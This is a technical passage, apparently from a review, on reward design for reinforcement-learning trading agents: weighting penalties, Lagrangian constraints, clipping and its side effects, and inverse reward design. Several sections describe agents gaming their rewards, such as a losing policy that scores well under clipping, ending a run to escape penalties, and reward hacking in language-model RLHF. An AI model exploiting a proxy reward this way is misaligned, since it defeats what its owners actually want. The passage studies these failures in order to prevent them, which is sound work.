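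The winning weights may also suit only one learning algorithm or discount factor. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for their grid world by how well agents did at the real task. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also tested 107 rewards with four learning algorithms. The correlation between rankings was 0.25 for PPO and A2C, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs of algorithms. One reward led to a score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

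These results come from a single grid world. The scores also cover the whole of training, so they partly measure how fast agents learned, and the final policies may have differed less than the scores did. Still, if a designer changes a trading agent's algorithm or discount factor, the old weights may no longer be good.

Language models can now run the search by writing a reward, reading the training results and revising it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the coefficients. The comparison also shows that an outside criterion can be flawed. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling, nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's measure, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural.

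### What a weighted sum can reach

Some compromises between objectives may be ones that no choice of weights can produce. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and an owner has no reason to choose a policy outside it.

Suppose an agent could learn any of three policies, and its owner cares about annual return and average drawdown, both in percentage points. The reward is the return minus $w$ times the drawdown.

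| Policy | Return | Average drawdown | Reward, $w = 1$ | Reward, $w = 1.5$ | Reward, $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1% | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 4 | 1.5 | −1 |
| C | 16% | 9% | 7 | 2.5 | −2 |

All three policies are on the Pareto front, and an owner who wants an average drawdown below 6% would choose B. But no weight $w$ makes B the best, because it beats A only if $w$ is below 1.25 and C only if $w$ is above 1.75. As $w$ rises past 1.5, the best policy jumps from C to A, so a designer tuning the weight would see either no change or a very large one.

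Randomising removes the gap in theory. If the agent flips a coin at the start of each year to choose between A and C, its expected return is 10% and its expected average drawdown is 5%, which is better than B. Li and colleagues prove the general result for problems with finitely many states and actions. When policies can be random and each objective is a discounted sum of rewards, the achievable combinations form a convex shape with flat sides, and a deterministic policy achieves each corner. Because the shape is convex, every point on its Pareto front is optimal for some weights. However, all the points along a flat edge are optimal for the same weights, so the weights alone can't select a particular mixture.

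The coin flip is less attractive to an owner with one account, who gets a drawdown of either 1% or 9% in any given year. Many agents, including Saidd's, never randomise after training because they always take the action with the highest estimated value.

The owner of a trading account can also give half the money to A and half to C. If no money moves between the halves, the whole account's fall from its peak, in dollars, cannot exceed the sum of the two separate falls. The owner then gets roughly the averages of the coin flip without the gamble. B is therefore useful mainly when the account is too small to divide or can hold only one position.

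The convexity result also applies only to components that add up over time. It doesn't cover the Treynor ratio of a whole trading record, because the ratio for a mixture of two policies is not the average of their ratios.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

Mapping the Pareto front by training a new agent for every set of weights is slow. Cornalba and colleagues instead train one network that receives the weights along with the market data. During training, the algorithm draws random weights and learns the value of each action under them. It also re-runs steps with other random weights to get more examples. The user can then change the weights without retraining the network.

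The four components were the latest logarithmic return, the average return, the Sharpe ratio, and a profit that counts only when the agent closes a position. The assets were three cryptocurrencies, Apple shares, an S&P 500 fund and an Indian stock index. The multi-weight agent generally did about as well as agents trained on a single component, and its results were more stable. It did clearly better on the closed-position profit when it couldn't take short positions. That component is zero at most steps, and the other three gave the network more frequent feedback.

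This result is encouraging, but the experiments were an easy test of trade-offs. All four reward components reward profit in some form, and none penalises turnover or drawdown, so the objectives rarely conflict. The main experiments also charged no trading fees. With a fee of 0.03%, both kinds of agent performed poorly, which Cornalba and colleagues attribute to the simple learning algorithm.

The method also becomes harder with more components. *C-MORL* (2024) notes that the space of possible weights grows exponentially with the number of objectives, so the network sees fewer examples near any one combination. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a second network that generates a complete policy for any weights. With either approach, the owner still has to choose the weights, and trying many of them on the same validation data brings back the problem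 of selecting weights that did well by luck.

### Setting a limit and letting the weight adjust

Owners often find it easier to state a limit than a weight. The problem then becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ without the penalty, $C$ is the expected cost, such as turnover or increases in drawdown, and $d$ is the limit. The Lagrangian method turns this back into a weighted sum, $J(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d)$, but it adjusts the weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training:

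$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(C_k - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint.

As an example, suppose the agent in the one-step model trades a stock index with a mean daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%. The reward keeps the earlier fixed variance penalty, and trading is free. The owner wants increases in drawdown to average at most 0.30% a day. In each round, the agent finds its best position for the current multiplier, and the multiplier is then updated with $\alpha = 0.2$ and the excess measured in percentage points.

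| Round | Multiplier | Position | Average daily increase in drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.468% |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.94 | 0.350% |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.84 | 0.315% |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.81 | 0.304% |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.80 | 0.301% |

The owner never had to guess the right weight, which was about 0.048. It also depends on the market. If the standard deviation halves to 0.5% and the mean return stays the same, the multiplier needed to meet the limit rises to 0.19. At the old weight, the agent would take a position of about 4.2 and exceed the limit by more than a factor of two.

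### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. One reason is that no fixed weight can produce some solutions, such as policy B above. Another is that designers can't specify the result they want directly through a penalty weight, so finding a suitable weight can take many training runs. In one example, a designer needed seven runs to find the weight that removed half of a neural network's parameters, while a constrained method can do it in one.

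Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the probability between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the closest penalty weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good penalty weight. The multiplier added only about 5% to the training time.

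They also argue that constraints improve accountability. Everyone can see when a trading firm raises its drawdown limit from 10% to 15%, but cutting a penalty weight from 0.05 to 0.03 looks like routine tuning, even though it may lead the agent to take just as much extra risk.

This evidence comes from supervised learning, but fixed penalties have also caused problems in reinforcement learning. In one simulated robot task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents with a penalty weight of 1 broke the constraint badly, while agents with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) suggests why one weight may not suit all of training. An untrained agent earns little, so a large penalty can dominate its reward and teach it only to avoid the penalty. Some of the trading agents that stopped trading may have failed this way.

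### Unstable multipliers

A multiplier can overshoot. In the example above, a step size of 0.6 makes it alternate between 0 and 0.10, so the position keeps switching between 1.25 and 0.31. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes such oscillations to delay, since the multiplier responds to past violations while the policy keeps changing.

The usual remedy is to make the multiplier depend on the current excess as well as the accumulated total. This damping also helps with a more basic problem, which is that some policies are not optimal for any multiplier. With only policies A, B and C available and a drawdown limit of 6%, B is such a policy, so the basic update would keep switching between A and C. Ramirez and colleagues give a smooth version, in which the task is to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. Every fixed weight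 pushes $x$ to one end of its range, and the basic multiplier method does not converge. With enough damping, the method found the correct answer for every limit they tested.

However, damping has its own settings, which can be hard to choose. In a task with several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that a damped method stayed reasonably stable only within a narrow range of settings. The owner of a trading agent who wants to limit drawdown, turnover and margin at once could face the same difficulty.

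Changing conditions can also cause oscillations. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) studies agents that bid for online advertisements under a daily budget, where traffic and competition follow a daily cycle. In common software, the policy learns from an estimate of the cost, which lags behind when conditions change, while the multiplier responds to the measured cost. Baelde shows that a regular mismatch between the estimated and measured costs can make the multiplier swing more and more widely, especially if it moves much faster than the policy.

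The default settings of three widely used libraries make the multiplier's step size 117 to 167 times the policy's, although the standard convergence theory assumes that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Using the same estimate for both removes the cause of the swings, but any error in the estimate then shifts the limit the agent obeys. Baelde derived this for a simplified linear model, and experiments with a neural-network agent supported it. He didn't test trading agents, but volatility in currency markets also follows a daily cycle.

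### Limits that hold only on average

The standard method limits the expected cost, which is an average. In the oscillating example, the increase in drawdown averages 0.29% a day over the two positions, which is within the 0.30% limit, but the agent exceeds that limit by more than half in every other round.

Averages over separate runs can be even more misleading. If the maximum drawdown is 5% in nine runs and 55% in the tenth, the average is 10%. An owner who set a 10% limit would probably not accept the tenth run.

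*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) gives a way to limit the probability of a violation instead. The agent's observations include the cost so far, and a penalty applies only in runs where the total cost $D$ reaches the limit $c$. The penalty is then $\lambda D$, which is at least $\lambda c$. Let $g$ be the reward that an agent would give up by never breaking the limit. The best policy under the penalty can't do worse than the policy that never breaks the limit, so its expected penalty is at most $g$. If $p$ is the probability of a violation, then

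$$p\,\lambda c \le g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le \frac{g}{\lambda c}$$

Suppose the drawdown limit is 10%, staying within it lowers the return by 5 percentage points, and the owner accepts a violation in 5% of runs. The weight must then be at least 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 10. This guarantee holds only if the agent finds the best policy, and the penalty makes that policy harder to find. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the penalty for the whole accumulated cost arrives in a single step, when the agent crosses the limit. The network has to learn a sudden jump in value at that point.

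Drawdown also depends on the account's past values, so the agent has to observe its current drawdown. If the probability method is applied to maximum drawdown, the agent must also observe the worst drawdown so far.

Another option is to enforce the limit on each trade. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts the portfolio's next value from a pessimistic return, equal to the recent average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then restricts trades that would take the predicted drawdown past the limit. With the daily index returns above and a multiple of 3, the pessimistic return is −2.95%. If the drawdown limit is 10%, an account 8% below its peak could then invest at most 0.74 of its value in the index, and one 9.5% below could invest at most 0.19. At 10% the account must hold only cash, and if cash earns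 nothing it can never recover enough to trade again. A sudden fall larger than the pessimistic return would still break the limit.

An agent that meets its limits in training may break them on new data. A multiplier stops rising once the training drawdown meets the limit, so it leaves no margin for a worse market. Ramirez and colleagues accept this objection but say fixed penalties have the same weakness.

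They recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for firm requirements, but advise enforcing a requirement directly when the system can, as action masking does for illegal orders. By this rule, a broker's margin requirement belongs in the mask, a maximum drawdown in a constraint and a mild dislike of volatility in the reward. If a constraint's multiplier never stops rising, it often means that no policy can meet the limit.

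### Weights that change with the market

A designer can also make a weight depend on market conditions through a fixed formula. *PPO-HRAP* does this for its penalty on increases in drawdown:

$$\lambda_t = \max\big(0,\; 0.05\,(1 + 0.5\, z_t)\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the VIX is above its average for the past year, clipped to [−3, 3], so the weight never exceeds 0.125. The agent observes $z_t$, so it can learn to respond to the changing weight on risk. If it couldn't observe $z_t$, the changes would only add noise to its reward.

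The formula is transparent, but it isn't obvious that the weight should rise with volatility. In the example with a limit on drawdown increases, halving the volatility raised the required weight from 0.048 to 0.19, because the agent would otherwise take a much larger position. If the standard deviation instead doubles from 1% to 2%, the variance penalty alone keeps the agent within the limit and the required weight is zero. Under a constant limit, then, the weight would fall as volatility rises, the opposite of *PPO-HRAP*'s adjustment. The comparison is inexact because *PPO-HRAP* has no separate variance penalty and caps its positions at the size of the account. None of its baselines is the same method with the weight fixed at 0.05, so its good results don't show whether the scaling helped.

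*Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025) lets the agent choose part of its own penalty weight. The penalty applies when the agent's option prices would allow other traders a riskless profit. At each step the agent can add to a fixed minimum weight, but this lowers its immediate reward if there is a violation. The paper argues that the agent will still raise the weight if this leads to fewer violations later. But if the chosen weight affects only the penalty and not what happens later, the agent's best choice is always to add nothing.

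### Inferring the weights

When an owner can't state a weight or a limit, the designer can infer the weight from the owner's choices between account records. Suppose the reward is again the return minus $w$ times the average drawdown. If the owner prefers a return of 5% with an average drawdown of 2% to a return of 8% with 6%, then $5 - 2w > 8 - 6w$, so $w$ is above 0.75. If the owner also prefers a return of 10% with a drawdown of 5% to a return of 6% with 1%, then $w$ is below 1, which puts it between 0.75 and 1.

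That range would select policy C from the earlier example, which has an average drawdown of 9%. If the owner rejects C, no single weight describes what they want, and a limit may suit them better. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds this kind of comparison into training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) checks an existing reward by measuring how well its ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's. It warns that the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't match what they believe.

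*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer has already written, including its weights, as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer gives forced liquidation a weight of 2.00 and tests the agent only in calm markets, where no liquidation happens. Any weight from 0.1 to 100 might have produced the same behaviour, so the test provides almost no evidence of how bad the designer thinks a liquidation is. Inverse reward design keeps all the plausible weights and has the agent act cautiously where those weights give different rewards, for example by reducing its leverage when volatility rises above anything in the training data.

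The grid-world study supports this view of rewards as evidence. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts' rewards worked when food and water were close together, but only 47% also worked when the two were far apart.

Later methods draw on more than one environment to work out what the designer wants. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method infers a range of objectives consistent with all of them. A trading designer could choose one set of weights for a calm year and another for a crash. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for environments likely to expose a fault in the current reward, so the designer can correct it. In a driving simulation, one such environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the agent crashed. Choosing environments by their apparent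 difficulty worked less well, because some of the most useful ones looked easy.

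## Clipping the total reward and what it hides

Even after a designer has settled the weights, the learner may receive a different number from the one they produce. Saidd's simulator adds up the weighted components to get a raw reward and then clips it:

$$R = \text{clip}(R_{\text{raw}},\, r_{\min},\, r_{\max}) = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{raw}},\, r_{\min}),\, r_{\max}\big)$$

Clipping the total reward to between −1 and 1 leaves a raw reward of 0.3 unchanged, turns 4 into 1, and turns −6 into −1. The PPO algorithm also has a clipping step, but it limits how far a single update can change an action's probability, as *DCPO* (2025) explains, and doesn't alter the reward.

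### Why designers clip

An agent like Saidd's learns by comparing its estimate of an action's value with a target, which is the latest reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Larger errors produce larger updates to the network. If most rewards are about 0.05 and a price jump produces −6, that one step can have an error over 100 times the usual size and undo what the network learned from many ordinary steps. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that doubling the targets in a deep network quadruples the updates to every layer except the last. Clipping each step's total reward to between −1 and 1 limits the targets, because with a discount factor of 0.99 no discounted sum of rewards can then exceed 100 in size.

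Saidd prefers clipping to running normalisation because running statistics change during training, which changes the learning objective. Clipping keeps the sign of each reward and the order of rewards within the bounds, though he acknowledges that it compresses large rewards. He mentions using normalisation in sensitivity analyses but reports none of these analyses, so no published experiment supports his choice.

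Saidd gives the clipping bounds only in an appendix, where the configuration for the full reward sets them to −1 and 1. His formula leaves them as symbols, and his table of core settings omits them.

### How a losing policy gets a good score

Suppose a designer measures profit in percent of the account and clips at −1 and 1. A policy gains 0.05 in 99% of hours and loses 6 in the other 1%, a pattern typical of selling options. Its average reward per hour is

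$$\text{raw: } 0.99 \times 0.05 - 0.01 \times 6 = -0.0105$$

$$\text{clipped: } 0.99 \times 0.05 - 0.01 \times 1 = +0.0395$$

Over 1,000 hours, the account loses about 10.5%, ignoring compounding, while the learner receives a total reward of 39.5. More training won't correct this, because this policy earns a higher clipped reward than staying in cash.

The upper bound removes most of each large gain from the reward, so it discourages policies with rare large gains, just as the lower bound favours those with rare large losses. A policy that loses 0.05 in 99% of hours and gains 6 in the rest makes an average of 0.0105 an hour, but its average clipped reward is −0.0395, so the agent learns to avoid it.

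Clipping also affects the size of the position. The table scales the losing policy up and down:

| Position size | Gain in a good hour | Loss in a bad hour | Raw average | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.6 | −0.00105 | −0.00105 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | −0.0105 | +0.0395 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 30 | −0.0525 | +0.2375 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.105 | +0.485 |

At a tenth of the original size, the bad hour stays within the bounds and the reward correctly discourages the trade. At larger sizes, clipping limits the penalty for the loss to 1 while the gains keep growing, so the agent gets a higher reward for making the losing trade ten times as large.

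Clipping also makes the reward depend on the timing of losses. Once the reward for an hour reaches the lower bound, further losses in that hour don't reduce it, so an agent that has to take a loss scores better by taking it all in one hour. With a lower bound of -1, a loss of 3 in one hour lowers the agent's score by 1, while a loss of 1 in each of three hours lowers it by 3.

The effect of clipping depends on the unit of profit. If the designer measures profit as a fraction of the account, the same policy gains 0.0005 or loses 0.06, and bounds of −1 and 1 have no effect. In dollars, on an account of USD 100,000, it gains USD 50 or loses USD 6,000, which are clipped to 1 and −1. The total reward is then the number of profitable hours minus the number of losing ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns of this effect, in which the agent maximises how often something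 good happens instead of how much it gains in total.

### The liquidation penalty in Saidd's reward

Saidd measures profit as a fraction, so ordinary trading doesn't come near his clipping bounds. His penalty weights, excluding the one for forced liquidation, add up to 0.50. If no penalty component exceeds 1, the account would have to lose at least half its value in an hour for the reward to reach −1 without a liquidation.

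A liquidation has a weight of 2.00, so it takes the raw reward below −1 by itself, and the learner receives −1 after clipping. The learner would receive the same reward if the weight were 1 or 200, so raising the weight would not make this agent more careful.

Once the total reaches the lower bound, the other penalties also stop affecting it. Suppose one agent is liquidated in an hour when it loses 5%, and another is liquidated in an hour when it loses 40%, right after adding to a losing position and using too much margin. The raw rewards are −2.05 and about −2.57, but both become −1. Because that −1 includes the trading loss, the liquidation adds 0.95 to the first agent's loss and at most 0.60 to the second's, so the extra penalty shrinks as the loss grows.

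Clipping also reduces how much reward an agent loses by being reckless. In the earlier calculation, the penalty for one liquidation in three years cancelled the reward from USD 10 an hour, and the trading loss reduced the reward further. With clipping, the reward from USD 5 an hour offsets both the penalty and the loss in the final hour.

Clipping would also strengthen the incentive to gamble under a penalty on the level of drawdown. In the earlier example, retreating to cash reduced the agent's reward by 3.0 through penalties, while a lost gamble reduced it by about 2.4. After clipping, the lost gamble reduces it by only 1.

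Saidd's bounds do little to stabilise learning because they are too wide to protect the network from price jumps. If hourly returns have a standard deviation of 0.05%, as assumed earlier, a reward of −1 is 2,000 standard deviations from zero. Even a 5% loss in an hour, which is 100 standard deviations, passes through unclipped. The bounds are still narrow enough to clip his liquidation penalty.

It is hard to tell how much this affected his results. The simulator records at every step whether clipping changed the reward, but he doesn't report how often it did. Any effect probably came from liquidations during training, since the final evaluation of the full-reward agent had none.

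Removing the clip might not restore the full penalty, because Saidd also trains with the Huber loss. This squares small errors, but beyond a threshold, usually 1, a larger error no longer produces a larger update. Apply it to the losing policy above, without clipping and treating each hour as a separate problem. The value estimate $q$ settles where the pull of the good hours balances the capped pull of the bad ones:

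$$0.99 \times (0.05 - q) = 0.01 \times 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q \approx 0.0399$$

The Huber loss hides the rare trading loss almost exactly as clipping does. Dividing all rewards by ten fixes this, because the trading loss shrinks to 0.6, which is within the Huber threshold, and the estimate then equals the true average. In Saidd's reward, a liquidation that the agent could not foresee would still count for only about 1 without clipping, if the Huber threshold is 1. He doesn't give the threshold he used.

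### Evidence from Atari games

Clipping became common through *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN and trained agents on seven video games with the same settings. Because scores differ greatly between games, the paper replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, which made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. It warned that this could hurt performance because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones. A designer with a single trading task doesn't need to handle different scoring scales across games, and can choose a suitable scale for the reward instead of clipping it.

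Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, give a simple example of how clipping hides differences in reward. In a bowling game with a single throw, hitting one pin earns the same clipped reward as hitting all ten, so any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, calls this aliasing, because very different game states can produce rewards that look identical.

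Van Hasselt's team proposed an alternative called Pop-Art. It keeps running estimates of the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the learning targets, and trains the network on normalised targets. Whenever the estimates change to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, it adjusts the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the last layer:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

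This leaves the network's predictions in the original units unchanged. Pop-Art therefore avoids much of Saidd's objection to running normalisation, because the agent still maximises the raw reward. It also limits extreme targets, so if each new target has a weight of 1/10,000 in the running estimates, no normalised target can exceed 100 in absolute value.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Pop-Art with clipping on 57 Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25. The agent with clipped rewards valued them equally, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games. The median difference in score was almost zero, but scores on individual games differed a lot in both directions.

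Clipping helped in some games. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and moved the game to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more points overall, because its strategy was safer. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this result to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than about a dozen seconds away.

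*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) later found clearer evidence in favour of clipping, using a different learning algorithm and eight seeds per game. Clipping performed significantly better than Pop-Art overall across the 57 games, although Pop-Art did much better on several, including Centipede. Unclipped rewards without any rescaling did very poorly. Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping does more than control scale, perhaps by changing how agents explore and take risks.

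They also found that their adaptive agent, which included Pop-Art, did better than the agent with the standard Atari settings on 28 simulated control tasks. The rewards in those tasks were already between 0 and 1, so we can't use this result to judge the harm from clipping.

The Atari results don't transfer easily to trading. Collecting rewards frequently is a good strategy in many Atari games, but a trading account can lose money despite frequent profitable trades. In Saidd's ablation, the profit-only agent had the highest win rate of the seven agents (35%) but less than half the return of the agent with the full reward.

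### Alternatives to clipping the total

The designer can instead clip each component separately and leave their sum unclipped. A liquidation then keeps its full weight of 2.00, and penalties for margin use and martingale additions in the same hour still count. But clipping the profit component at a 1% loss would hide the rare 6% loss, just as clipping the total does. *PPO-HRAP* uses a narrower clip that caps the drawdown weight but not the amount of drawdown the penalty can count.

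**Smooth squashing.** A squashing function compresses large numbers gradually, so a worse loss always produces a lower value. Pohlen's team applies one to the estimated values instead of the rewards:

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + 0.01\,z$$

Pohlen and colleagues prove that applying $h$ doesn't change the best policy when every action has a certain outcome, but market outcomes are uncertain. For the losing policy above, $h(0.05)$ is about 0.0252 and $h(-6)$ is about −1.706, so the average is 0.99 × 0.0252 − 0.01 × 1.706 = +0.0079. The losing policy therefore still looks better than staying in cash, which is worth zero.

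A simple example environment in *AlphaZeroBeta* uses the logarithmic return as its reward, which is the logarithm of the new account value divided by the old one. This magnifies large losses instead of hiding them. A 50% loss gives a reward of −0.69 and a 90% loss gives −2.30. However, it compresses large gains, and a near-total loss still produces a very large negative reward, so the network needs some other protection.

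Aldridge and colleagues divide returns by recent volatility. This makes calm and turbulent periods comparable, but it magnifies a jump that follows a calm period. A 3% fall counts as −6 if recent volatility was 0.5%, and as −1 if it was 3%.

Pop-Art only shifts and rescales the targets, so it doesn't change which policy has the higher average reward. It works less well when the scale of the reward grows during the task. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, give investing as an example, since profits grow with the investor's capital. They tested Pop-Art on a game that began as Pong and switched to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger. Over five seeds, the agent made no real progress past Pong, probably because rescaling for the large rewards made the small ones almost negligible. Measuring profit as a fraction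 of the account avoids much of this problem in trading.

**Splitting the reward into bounded parts.** Dann and Thangarajah propose a method that fills a series of buckets of width 1, 2, 4 and so on. A loss of 6 fills the first two and three quarters of the third, so the network learns from the values −1, −1 and −0.75. A weighted sum recovers the full amount, 1 + 2 + 4 × 0.75 = 6. For the losing policy, the averages of the three parts are 0.0395, −0.01 and −0.0075, and

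$$0.0395 - 2 \times 0.01 - 4 \times 0.0075 = -0.0105$$

The first part is the clipped average, and the other two contain the losses that clipping would have discarded. The method made much more progress than Pop-Art and squashing in two games with fast-growing rewards. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both in three and lost to one of them in another. When large losses are rare, the network still has to learn the other two parts from very few examples.

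Bertašius's simulator ends the run when the account reaches zero, so the agent loses all its future rewards. This deters the agent only as much as those rewards are worth. Saidd's full-reward agent earned about 0.45 from profit over 20,000 hours. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future profit at any moment is worth about 0.0023, the same as a 0.23% loss. If the agent expects more penalties than profit, it gains by ending the run. Ending the run therefore needs its own penalty, large enough to outweigh any penalties the agent would escape.

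The table shows the value an agent would learn for the losing policy, given enough data and a squared-error loss. Staying in cash has a value of zero in every row.

| Treatment | Value of the losing policy |
|---|---|
| No clipping | −0.0105 |
| Clip to between −1 and 1 | +0.0395 |
| Clip to between −5 and 1 | −0.0005 |
| Square-root squashing | +0.0079, in squashed units |
| Pop-Art, in original units | −0.0105 |
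| Bounded parts, recombined | −0.0105 |

### Bounded rewards in language-model training

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) makes a better case for an upper bound. It studies language models trained on a reward that another model has learned from human preferences. Lowering the upper bound on this reward reduced reward hacking. The paper recommends a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

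A very high score from a learned reward model is often a mistake, so there is little to gain from pursuing it. This argument for clipping is weaker in trading, where a large profit in an account record is usually real unless the price data or the simulator is wrong. The argument also covers only the upper bound, and the greater danger in trading is that the lower bound hides losses.

Clipping may matter less when the rest of the training is stable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five clipping ranges with no clipping on a language model that solves school mathematics problems. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% without a clear pattern. The widest range, −10 to 10, gave the lowest accuracy, and no clipping tied for the highest. The paper concludes that clipping was of secondary importance.

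*Trading-R1* (2025), a different paper from *Trade-R1*, trains a language model to make trading decisions. It clips the reward for each decision to between $-\gamma b$ and $b$, where $\gamma$ is a penalty factor, not the discount factor. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the largest possible penalty is bigger than the largest possible reward. For the losing policy above, with $b = 1$, $\gamma$ would have to be at least 4.95 for the policy to stop looking profitable.

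### Setting the bounds and logging their effect

The safest lower bound is below the worst reward the simulator can produce. In Saidd's reward, a liquidation subtracts 2.00, losing the whole account subtracts 1.00, and the other penalties subtract up to 0.50 if none of their components exceeds 1. The worst total is therefore −3.5, so a bound of −4 would preserve the full liquidation penalty and still limit the effect of some errors in the price data. An upper bound of 1 is high enough for his hourly steps, since at 30x leverage the price would have to move 3.3% in an hour to double the account.

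If rewards of −3.5 make training unstable, the designer can divide every weight by four and keep the bounds at −1 and 1. This doesn't change which policy is best, and it brings the liquidation penalty within the usual threshold of the Huber loss. Ordinary hourly rewards shrink to a quarter of their size, which may slow learning, but Pop-Art could help with that.

A designer who lets clipping change some rewards should log how much it removes as well as how often. In the losing policy, clipping affects only 1% of hours but removes 5 each time. That averages 0.05 per hour, nearly five times the policy's true average loss. The log should record the upper and lower bounds separately, because hidden gains and losses can cancel out in a single average.

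A reasonable limit on the average reward that clipping hides is a tenth of the smallest difference the owner cares about. Here that is the difference of 0.0105 between the losing policy and staying in cash, so the limit is about 0.001 per hour. A lower bound of $-b$ hides $0.01 \times (6 - b)$ per hour, so $b$ must be at least 5.9. That is almost the full loss of 6, so clipping would serve little purpose here.

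The designer also has to repeat the measurement during training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses a clipped penalty in language-model training and bounds the resulting error by the average amount that clipping removes under the current policy. Collecting more data does not reduce this error, but a change in the policy can increase it. An agent that rarely reaches the clipping limits before training may reach them often once it has learned that losses beyond them add no further penalty. Saidd's simulator already logs enough to plot the amount that clipping removes over training and see which component caused it. The plot can't show losses larger than any in the training data.

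## Why maximising a weighted proxy can lower the real objective

An unclipped reward with sensible-looking weights can also rise while the owner's real objective falls. Researchers have worked out fairly general conditions under which this happens.

### Three kinds of fault

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards into three types. The trading cases in the table are illustrations:

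| Fault | What is wrong with the proxy | Trading case |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It has the right quantities in the wrong proportions | The owner would give up a point of return to avoid a point of drawdown, but the reward gives drawdown a weight of 0.05 |
| Ontological | It uses a different quantity to capture the same idea | The owner fears large losses, but the reward penalises hourly volatility, which can stay low for an option seller until a crash |
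| Scope | It measures over too narrow a range of times or places | The reward measures drawdown at each hour's close and misses falls within the hour, when the broker can still liquidate the account |

Adjusting the weights fixes only errors in the weights. For example, raising the weight on hourly volatility penalises harmless swings more, but it still adds almost nothing to an option seller's penalty in a calm year.

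### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, lockdown policy in an epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each proxy with a second reward representing the true objective, trained agents on the proxy, and scored them on both rewards. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

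| Fault | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

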